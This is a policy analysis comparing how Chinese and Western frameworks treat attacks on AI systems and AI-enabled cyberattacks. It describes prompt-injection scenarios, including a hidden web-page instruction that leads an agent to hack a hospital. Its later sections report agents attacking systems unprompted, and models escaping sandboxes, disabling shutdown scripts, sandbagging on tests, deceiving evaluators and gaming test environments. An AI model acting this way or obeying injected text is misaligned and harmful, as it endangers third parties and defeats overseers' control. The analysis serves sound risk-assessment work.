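# Securing AI systems and AI-enabled cyberattack in Chinese and Western risk frameworks

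## Two kinds of cyber risk and the bodies that assess them

Artificial intelligence creates two kinds of cyber risk. Attackers can steal, corrupt or trick an AI system. They can also use AI to break into other computers, or let the AI carry out the attack on its own. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers in China and the West have written frameworks that list these risks and ways to address them. "Western" here means American, British and EU bodies and developers, which often differ among themselves. A common view holds that Chinese frameworks deal mainly with attacks on AI and Western ones with attacks that use AI. Whether this view is right matters in practice because two governments that want to test a model together for cyber misuse must first agree on what they are testing for.

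### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Securing AI systems means protecting models, training data, weights, software and computing hardware from attack, theft or tampering. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone who obtains a copy of them has the model itself.

Such attacks take several forms. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email telling an inbox assistant to forward its owner's bank statements to a stranger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent, a model connected to tools for browsing, running programs or sending messages. Data poisoning happens during training. For example, spammers can get a filter to let their messages through by marking them as harmless in its training data. Weight theft can be as simple as an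 employee copying files to a drive, and it lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a component that the developer takes from someone else, for instance by planting a back door in a code library.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy sorts these attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft for comment that concentrates on attacks against agents.

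An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack, against any system, that AI carries out or helps an attacker carry out. When AI helps an attacker, the relevant measure is offensive uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the attacker could do with other available tools. A fraudster who could have copied a phishing email from a forum gains little from a chatbot that writes the same email, but one who knows no English gains a good deal if the chatbot lets them write flawless letters to a London firm's accountants.

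Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, written at Google DeepMind, distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which adds speed and scale. A gang that already writes good phishing letters gets the latter if it can send ten thousand tailored ones where it used to send fifty. American guidance on measuring uplift is still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared as a first public draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". A September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use it in place of "AI", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports.)

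In an autonomous attack, an AI agent plans and carries out the steps with little or no human direction. For example, an operator might give the agent the name of a company. Without further instruction, the agent then finds a forgotten server, tries known flaws until one works, and copies the customer database. Autonomy comes in degrees. The same agent may also provide uplift if its operator could not have carried out the attack alone.

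The distinction between attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI is not new. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a US think tank, called these "effect on model" and "effect on world". It observed that catalogues of attackers' methods typically covered only the first, and urged the maintainers of MITRE ATLAS, an American catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to add the second. The paper thus found in American security practice much the same focus on attacks against AI systems that people now attribute to China. However, ATLAS is a working tool for security staff, so it is weak evidence of what AI developers or governments were worrying about at the time.

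More recent American guidance covers both kinds of risk. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft profile to help organisations apply its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft has three overlapping parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, is still in development.

### The stages of a cyberattack

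A break-in usually takes several steps, which security specialists often divide into seven stages using a model from the US defence company Lockheed Martin. To see at which stages attackers try to use AI, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts catalogued by Google's threat analysts. The right-hand column gives examples of what people wanted from the AI.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What attackers sought from AI |
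|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target's networks, software and staff | Details of published software flaws, the target's infrastructure and its personnel |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious file or tool | Encryption for existing malware; fake company profiles |
| Delivery | Gets the tool or message to the target | More persuasive emails for business fraud |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw or stolen credential to get in | Ways to exploit routers; entry to a mail server with a scrambled password |
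| Installation | Makes the foothold last | A way to install an Outlook plug-in silently |
| Command and control | Steers the compromised machines from outside | Code for reading Windows event logs remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | Help finding sensitive documents and copying mail out of compromised accounts |

Attackers can therefore use AI at every stage of an attack. But the catalogue records attempts, and an attacker who asked for help with a router may not have got into one. Most entries also describe a person asking for help with a single task, whereas an autonomous agent would move from stage to stage by itself.

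Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the danger from AI depends on which stage of an attack it makes easier, because some stages take far more effort than others. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take an expert months, which has kept some kinds of attack in the hands of well-funded groups. A model that removes this work would let more people attack, whereas speeding up an already easy stage would change little. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for the bottlenecks in typical attacks and test models on those. They also criticize existing tests for concentrating on exploitation and neglecting reconnaissance, evading detection and maintaining access. A framework that covers AI-enabled attack can therefore still miss much of the risk if its tests cover only one of the seven stages.

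### A case that belongs to both kinds

Suppose a company sends an AI agent to compare suppliers on the web. One supplier's page contains instructions in white text on a white background, which human visitors cannot see. They are to stop the research, break into a certain hospital's server and send the patient files to an outside address. The agent takes the hidden text for instructions it should follow, so it scans the server, finds an unpatched flaw, gets in and copies the files.

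For the company, this was a failure in the security of an AI system, because someone hijacked its agent by prompt injection. For the hospital, it was an autonomous AI-enabled attack, since nobody directed the agent after it read the page. Both descriptions are equally correct, and the harm required both the hijacking and the break-in. If the page hijacks one visiting agent in ten, and a hijacked agent gets into the server one time in five, the hospital loses its files in 2% of visits (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Halving either probability would halve that rate. Engineers could do this by making the agent harder to trick, or by making sure that a tricked agent has neither the skill nor the access to break in.

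If there had been no hidden paragraph and the agent had attacked the server because that looked like the quickest way to finish its research, the case would involve only one of the two kinds of risk. Nobody would have compromised the agent, but the hospital would be no better off. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made this distinction when it asked industry how to secure agents. According to MeriTalk, its request covered hijacking and back doors, and separately the behaviour of "uncompromised models". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) classes both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents.

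Weight theft also connects the two kinds of risk. Securing the weights of a model that can hack protects both the developer's property and anyone a thief could attack with the model. Counting the paragraphs a framework gives to each kind of risk is therefore a poor way to compare China with the West. A Chinese rule against hijacking agents and an American limit on agents' hacking skills may both be meant to prevent the same attack on a hospital.

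### Testing what a model can do, and what it will do for a user

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it is trying to complete the task. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart ran one on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The tasks included writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

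Evaluators use several kinds of test. The simplest are question-and-answer tests of knowledge. Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is an isolated network that imitates a real organisation's systems, and it can show whether a model can complete several stages of an attack in a row. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The results all depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, training and computing power that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to bring out its ability.

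A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop users from using a model's dangerous abilities. For example, a tester takes the role of a criminal, asks for working malware in fifty different ways and counts how often the model supplies it. A highly capable model can do better on this test than a weak one if its safeguards are stronger.

Confusing a model's capability with its safeguards leads to bad conclusions. If a model refuses every request in a hacking test, it scores zero, and a careless reader will conclude that it cannot hack. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because users can train away the refusals. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. For these models, a good safeguard score provides limited reassurance, and the capability score is a better guide to the capabilities attackers will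 eventually have.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish "safety", the prevention of accidents and unintended harm, from "security", the prevention of deliberate attack. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the control of politically sensitive content. Readers have to infer the intended meaning from context.

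Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. In February 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued a standard for chatbots and similar services, with an English title beginning "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), reasoning that the document deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Yet the standard also tells providers to pay attention to the risk that people use generative AI to write malware, which is an AI-enabled attack and therefore a security matter. The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses both words, with "safety" in the title and a first principle that calls for "equal emphasis on development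 and security".

Observers can thus form opposite impressions of *anquan*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas differ fundamentally, citing a set of standards from China's internet regulator. Sheehan saw growing common ground, based partly on a Communist Party decision of July 2024. The decision called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage on food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He inferred from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public. Both readings can be right about their own documents, because the meaning of *anquan* depends on what a given text tells people to prevent, which its title does little to indicate.

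English usage also shifts. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and an American document about "SI" may be about ordinary software.

### Who assesses the risks

China's central regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet, data and AI and can issue binding rules. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under it and writes the AI Safety Governance Framework with the country's computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding but often foreshadows binding standards. For example, four months after the first version, TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Version 3.0, of September 2026, has a separate category for AI-enabled attack. The Ministry of State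 Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-affiliated research institute that publishes much technical work on AI safety and helped draft TC260's 2024 standard. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety and covers Chinese policy in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. According to the newsletter, leading Chinese institutions launched an association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

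The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, though its best-known evaluations carry the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes work on both kinds of risk. The center helps improve the security of AI systems and tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity listed as the first example. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

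The US center has few resources for its remit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. According to the report, the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The draft on measuring uplift came out two weeks after the report, so the center was still issuing guidance.

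The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It supervises how developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The main Western ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add protections or hold a model back. The main Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba's cloud business and Zhipu, helped draft the 2024 standard that their own services must meet.

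### Three readings of the difference

The common view may be right that Chinese frameworks focus on securing AI systems, their data and their output, and rarely address what an attacker could do with a capable model. Or it may have been right once but be out of date, because Chinese policy and Chinese laboratories have since begun to address AI-enabled attacks and the gap has largely closed. Chinese and Western frameworks may also now list the same dangers but differ in measurement and enforcement: who runs demanding tests, on which models, whether anyone publishes the results, and whether a bad result can stop a release.

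## The case that Chinese rules mainly protect AI systems and data

Under the standard that supports the registration of chatbots in China, a company must check its model's answers to at least a thousand questions on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and other people's privacy. It must also look for back doors in the model and audit its underlying code. The standard contains no test of whether the model can break into a computer. That omission is the best evidence for the common view that Chinese frameworks deal mainly with the security of AI systems, their data and their output. But this view overlooks how much of what Chinese rules cover is unrelated to either securing AI systems or preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks.

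### The risks in the governance framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, half "inherent" in the technology and half arising when people apply it. The table below sorts them by kind of cyber risk. A risk counts as an attack on AI if much of its description concerns someone stealing, corrupting or exploiting a model, its data, its software or its hardware.

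| Kind of risk | Entries in Framework 1.0 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI | Theft and tampering; adversarial attack (inputs crafted to mislead a model); improper content and poisoning in training data; data leakage; defects and back doors; computing infrastructure; security flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | 7 |
| AI-enabled attack | Abuse for cyberattacks; misuse of dual-use technologies, including cyber weapons | 2 |
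| Other | Explainability; bias; robustness; unreliable output; illegal collection of data; poor annotation; supply-chain disruption; harmful content; misleading users; leaks by careless staff; economic and social security; crime; information cocoons; cognitive warfare; discrimination and inequality; social order; loss of control | 17 |

Some entries could be classified differently. The one on robustness mentions malicious interference, and the one on economic and social security mentions external attacks, so both could count as attacks on AI. The entry on misleading users could count as an AI-enabled attack, because it includes AI-generated faces and voices that fool identity checks, which could be one step in a break-in. Moving all three changes the count from seven attacks on AI and two AI-enabled attacks to nine and three. A stricter count, which leaves out every entry that mixes an attack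 with something else, such as the one that puts cyber weapons beside nuclear and biological ones, gives five and one. On any of these counts, attacks on AI outnumber AI-enabled attacks by at least three to one.

However, the largest group is "other". Two of its entries, on illegal data collection and careless leaks, protect data, though more from misuse and accidents than from attackers. With the seven entries on attacks against AI, that makes nine of 26. The framework therefore devotes more entries to protecting AI and data than to AI-enabled attack, but it devotes the most to bias, false or forbidden content, and the effects of AI on society.

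Counting entries also has a serious weakness because the totals depend on how the drafters divided the material. They gave theft, poisoning and back doors separate entries, while the single entry on abuse for cyberattacks covers six techniques: exploiting software flaws, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, phishing, scanning networks and social engineering. If each technique had its own entry, AI-enabled attack would have seven entries including cyber weapons, as many as attacks on AI. A list also doesn't show which risks matter most to the government. Sheehan and Singer call the Party's priorities a key open question about version 2.0, which TC260 published in September 2025.

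The reported count of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 does not separate attacks on AI from attacks that use it. Part of the increase falls in the "other" group. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from the office of Europe's standardization expert in China, version 2.0 adds a third category, "derivative risks", which includes job losses, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education.

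### What providers must test before release

The framework is voluntary, so the rules that providers must satisfy are better evidence of what the state wants them to do. The main binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, but leaves its content to other documents. As SESEC explains, TC260's basic requirements of February 2024 supplied the standard for the assessment. Providers had to submit an assessment report when they filed a service with the regulator. They could build on another company's foundation model only if that company had filed it too.

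The 2024 requirements included the malware warning described earlier. TC260 placed it in the general provisions, in a sentence that also mentioned biological and chemical weapons and AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The assessment chapter had headings for training data, generated content and refusals, but none for these dangers. Providers therefore had to pay attention to malware but had no prescribed test for it.

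A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since built on those requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but the document supports filing and registration, so a provider that wants to register a service has good reason to follow it. Its requirements no longer include the sentence about malware.

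The standard lists 31 risks that a provider must look for in its model's output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine or finance. The standard's reference methods turn the list into numerical tests.

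| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
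| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse every question about China. Its questions must cover the country's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. For the test of ordinary answers, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must update it every month. The provider also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and updates it every week.

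None of the 31 risks mentions malware, software flaws or intrusion. The closest is a catch-all in the first group for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A tester could use it to ask for malicious code, but could also fill the required fifty questions with something else. Even a tester who did ask would learn little about the danger. If fifty of the 2,000 questions requested malware and the tester used the whole bank, a model that answered all fifty but made no other mistake would still pass, with 97.5% of its answers acceptable. A model that answered twenty such requests in a refusal test of 500 questions and refused the rest would also pass, with a refusal rate of 96%.

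These evaluations all test safeguards, and the standard has none that measures cyberattack capability. A model that is skilled at hacking but refuses to help would therefore score the same as one with no hacking ability.

The standard includes protections for AI systems. Providers must regularly audit their development frameworks and code, fix the flaws they find and inspect the model for back doors. They must monitor user input for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial inputs. They must also keep the machines that train the model separate from those that serve users, so that an attacker who gets into one cannot easily reach the other. Under the standard's reference methods, assessors check these measures largely by reading documents. For back doors, for example, an assessor looks for a technical plan and inspection records. The assessor does not have to plant a back door to see whether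 the provider finds it, or try a prompt injection.

So the standard has numerical tests for content, required procedures for the security of AI systems, and nothing specific for hacking ability. This supports the common view on AI-enabled attack but undermines its claim that Chinese rules mainly protect AI systems and data. A provider with excellent security would still fail the numerical tests if its model gave too many politically unacceptable answers.

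The standard also has limits as a control on AI companies. Its translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. The standard also covers services offered to the public. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese legal experts and industry figures writing in *Science* described the country's rules as focused on service providers, with exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights without the assessment it would need to run a public chatbot on the same model. This gap is important for hacking because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals that the standard tests.

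Two companion standards cover training data (GB/T 45652) and annotation (GB/T 45674), which means labelling examples or writing answers for a model to learn from. China finalized both in April 2025. CSET has translated the drafts, including *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. In its introduction to the annotation draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET explains that "safety and security" there covers physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Both standards deal with what goes into a model, so neither is a natural place for a test of what the finished model can do to a computer network.

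In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, adding an article on AI. Under Article 20, which is in a chapter on what the state should promote, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, strengthen the monitoring and evaluation of risks, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. AI Safety in China points out that the article creates no new duties for developers and does not directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It therefore does not require developers to do any extra testing before release.

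### The regulator behind the standards

One explanation for this pattern is that TC260, the Cyberspace Administration above it and the emergency response centre that helps write the framework all worked on online content, personal data and network protection before chatbots existed. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary drivers. The 31 risks closely match that description.

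The committee's influence may also have grown because the regulator has held back from making new law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, after its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to issue further binding rules. It has stayed involved through TC260 and the framework's yearly updates. If so, the way a cybersecurity committee classifies risks strongly affects which AI risks companies hear about.

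TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published in September 2025, sort incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks. The cyberattack category covers attacks on AI, such as tampering with a model or flooding a service with traffic until it fails. If an AI system shares hacking techniques with a user, the guidelines class this as a content security incident, alongside other harmful and illegal information. An official who thinks of hacking advice as forbidden content will naturally test for it by asking the model for such advice and checking whether it refuses. That approach makes some sense for a chatbot that explains how to crack a password, but it works badly for an agent that cracks the password itself, because the harm lies in what the agent does and there may be no objectionable text to filter.

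This institutional account explains the emphasis on content better than it explains the missing test of hacking ability. An emergency response team handles cyberattacks, so one would expect it to worry about AI that makes them easier. Chinese cybersecurity specialists may have worried about this but seen better defences as the remedy. Han Honggui, a computer science dean at Beijing University of Technology, warned in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that AI-driven malware can change its form to evade signature-based detection, and that compromising one machine can set off a chain reaction across networks. He proposed defences that predict and adapt, along with stronger protection for AI models. AI Safety in China observes that his proposals centre on using AI for defence rather than curbing its misuse. One essay cannot establish what the regulator thinks, but it shows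 that a specialist can take AI-enabled attack seriously without proposing any limit on the models.

### Misuse for cyberattack was already in version 1.0

The main objection to the common view is that TC260 named AI-enabled attack in the first edition of its framework, in September 2024. The entry begins, "AI can be used in launching automatic cyberattacks or increasing attack efficiency". After listing the six techniques, it adds that they lower the threshold for attacks and make defence harder. The entry thus covers greater speed, attacks by less skilled people and a degree of automation. The first two correspond to Rodriguez and colleagues' throughput and capability uplift. The separate entry on dual-use technologies describes cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets.

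The countermeasures are much weaker than the description of the risk. A table at the end of the framework matches each risk to technical measures, and it lists only one for abuse in cyberattacks. Developers and providers should set up a protection mechanism to prevent anyone from interfering or tampering with the model while it runs, so that its outputs stay reliable. This measure protects the AI system itself. It could help if an attacker had to corrupt a model before getting malware out of it, and a generous reading might also cover people who trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. But it does nothing to stop a paying customer from asking an untouched model to write a thousand phishing emails, because the model's output is still reliable in that case.

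The measures for data and model security fit their risks better. The table lists five measures against improper content and poisoning in training data, including using accurate data from legitimate sources and promptly filtering out wrong or biased material. Theft, tampering and adversarial attack each have only one measure, as cyberattack does. That measure calls for secure development standards from design to maintenance, to remove as many security flaws as possible and make models more robust. It is general, but an engineer who followed it would make the model harder to steal or fool. The cyberattack entry differs because an engineer could carry out its only measure in full and the misuse it describes would be just as easy as before.

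The entry on dual-use technologies does somewhat more to address AI-enabled cyberattack. Its measures tell providers to limit services to what users need, remove features that people might abuse, and trace what customers do with the system. A provider could use all three against someone building a cyber weapon. But the framework's examples of uses to prevent are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A measure on training data also calls for developers to exclude sensitive material in those four fields. The framework includes cyber weapons in its description of the risk, but neither measure mentions them. One reason may be that a developer can leave out documents on nerve agents without much loss to ordinary users, whereas the code and flaw reports that teach a model to attack software also teach it to repair software.

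In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 also recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life. This is the closest the document comes to the capability thresholds that Western developers publish. But TC260 gives no figure, and the threshold concerns general capacity, so a small model with unusual hacking skill might fall below it. In its guidelines, TC260 tells developers to run regular safety and security tests, including in isolated environments, but does not ask them to find out what a model could do for an attacker. It also says service providers should reserve the right to cut off users whom they catch misusing a system, which does guard against AI-enabled attack, but only after the provider has noticed the misuse.

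AI Safety in China similarly found soon after the release that the technical measures largely lacked provisions against loss of control or misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The common view therefore holds in a narrower form. By 2024 Chinese standards drafters had recognized AI-enabled attack as a risk, but they had not told anyone to measure it and had offered little to prevent it.

### What changed in version 2.0

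Sheehan and Singer see substantial changes in version 2.0, mainly on open models, effects on work and society, and catastrophic risks. The changes on open models matter most for cyberattack. Sheehan and Singer describe the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models. In it, TC260 warns that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The second warning concerns deliberate misuse and could cover a gang that trains a free model to write malware.

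The proposed remedy, however, is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws pass from foundation and open-source models to later ones. This addresses defects that spread by accident, but a criminal can retrain a model that has no flaws, so even a thorough assessment would not prevent this misuse. Sheehan and Singer call the countermeasures for open models "unsatisfying", though they consider the acknowledgement of misuse significant in itself. Version 1.0 has a similar mismatch, with TC260 responding to a danger from attackers with a measure for securing the model.

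The new text describes in more detail than the old one how people might misuse a model's knowledge to cause catastrophic harm. It warns that extremists could obtain information on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through systems that look up documents while composing an answer. It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against AI escaping human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer's account of these changes includes no new measure aimed at AI-enabled attacks, although being able to halt an AI system quickly would help if an agent started breaking into other people's computers.

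TC260 also introduced a method for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the method into a formal standard. Because intelligence is one of the three factors, that standard could in principle make a model's hacking skill count towards its grade. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as still high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. The framework calls on each industry's regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields. A bank regulator might well examine how an AI system could fail inside a bank, but would have less reason to assess whether the underlying model could hack into one.

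The guidelines for companies became more practical too. Version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users, while Version 2.0 organizes its advice by stage, from research through deployment to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures across these stages. They include being able to restore an earlier version of a model, checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs during operation. These measures mostly make AI systems more secure and their failures easier to trace, though logs could also help investigators find out who used a model in an attack.

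Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0's call for an "AI safety assessment system" especially important because they expect China to turn its frameworks into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They also judge that Chinese evaluation of frontier AI risks lagged behind American work in 2025. Both points matter for AI-enabled attack, because a regulator can hardly include it in an approval test without a reliable way to measure it.

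## The case that Chinese policy now treats AI-enabled attack as a risk in its own right

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September at the opening of China's National Cybersecurity Week, gives AI-enabled attack its own category. It also adds categories for AI agents and for robots and other machines that AI controls. In the 2024 version, AI-enabled attack was one of 26 entries, and the only measure against it was to stop people tampering with a model.

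TC260 says in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It puts cyberattack first among the new dangers, saying that AI has made attacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, and that this is changing the contest between attackers and defenders. It then mentions cyber risks that extend into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

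### Three entries on cyberattack

The new category's heading translates roughly as "risks of impact on cybersecurity". Its first entry is the spread of attack capability. According to TC260, attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving orders in everyday language, or even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Someone who has never written a program could type "get into this firm's payroll server" and leave the technical work to the model. Rodriguez and colleagues would call this capability uplift. The entry also mentions larger, longer attacks that are harder to notice, so skilled attackers would benefit too.

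In the second entry, TC260 warns that protection relying on fixed rules and samples may fail structurally, much as Han Honggui had argued in the Party School's newspaper. Much security software looks for known patterns, such as the fingerprint of a file from an earlier attack. If AI rewrites the malicious file for every victim, no copy matches the fingerprint. TC260 adds that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. The entry does not specify whose balance, but it probably means the balance between countries, since a country with weaker models would find fewer of its own software flaws before an adversary did.

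The third entry covers an agent that is given a legitimate task but oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and breaks into a system by itself. Suppose an accountant asks an agent for a sales report, and the agent lacks access to one of the databases it needs. The agent might guess the administrator's password and take the figures. TC260 writes that, in severe cases, such behaviour could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

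Refusals and account bans do little against this danger, because the accountant's request was harmless. In a box on autonomous attack, TC260 attributes the problem to two developments together: models have become better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, and agents built on them can use networks, run programs and change files. If behavioural limits, isolation of the working environment and live monitoring are all too weak, a mistake in a model's reasoning can lead directly to a real action. TC260 refers to tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broke out of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

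Each entry would need its own kind of test. Evaluators could measure the spread of attack capability by running an uplift study with beginners. They could check whether defences are falling behind by running AI-driven attacks against the security products that companies use. They could test for unprompted attacks by giving an agent an ordinary job in which breaking into a system is a shortcut, and counting how often the agent takes it. A skilled model that never attacks unasked would do well on this last test but would still be dangerous if a criminal used it. The single entry in version 1.0 listed techniques such as phishing and password cracking, so it was less useful to evaluators deciding what to measure.

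### Attacks on AI still fill more of the list

TC260 kept its old concerns when it added the new category. Version 3.0 covers the security of AI systems in its long section on "inherent" risks and again in its category for agents.

| Target | What attackers could do, according to Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Model | Feed it misleading inputs or malicious instructions; alter its weights; plant a back door |
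| Data | Tamper with training data, or with the documents, web pages and stored memory that a finished system consults |
| Computing hardware | Exploit flaws in chips or scheduling platforms to steal weights, hijack training or waste computing power |
| Software components | Exploit flaws and back doors in development frameworks, or in the plug-ins and skills that agents use |
| Agents | Steal credentials, redirect an agent's goal, poison its tools, corrupt or copy its memory |

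The section on inherent risks has 17 entries. Four clearly describe attacks on AI: injection, poisoning, hardware and components. All four entries on agents also mention attackers, though some cover design faults as well. This gives eight entries on attacks against AI, or ten if we include the borderline ones on data leaks and on guardrails that users can remove. Three entries cover AI-enabled attack, or four if we include one on models that seize access without permission. The balance in these parts of the framework is close to that of version 1.0, though, as before, such totals are weak evidence of priorities. The more important change is that TC260 now distinguishes a person who attacks with AI from an agent that attacks without being asked.

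TC260 uses the heading "supply-chain security" to discuss countries that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. A Western security engineer would expect the heading to cover tampered code libraries, which TC260 puts under components. Two governments could therefore agree to "assess supply-chain risk" and later find that they disagree about whether it means sabotage or sanctions.

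The entry on injection attacks also keeps some of the older focus on content, since the harm it describes is a tricked model bypassing its guardrails and producing illegal information. A tricked agent can do more than produce text, and TC260 covers this under agents, where it lists goal hijacking. The hijacked agent in the hospital example would belong there, while the agent that attacked on its own initiative would belong in the new cyberattack category.

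AI-enabled attack could also belong in a third place, under the inherent-risk entry on models that behave in ways people don't expect. The entry covers models that take over accounts and resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. A box beside it cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 doesn't name the models or laboratories involved.

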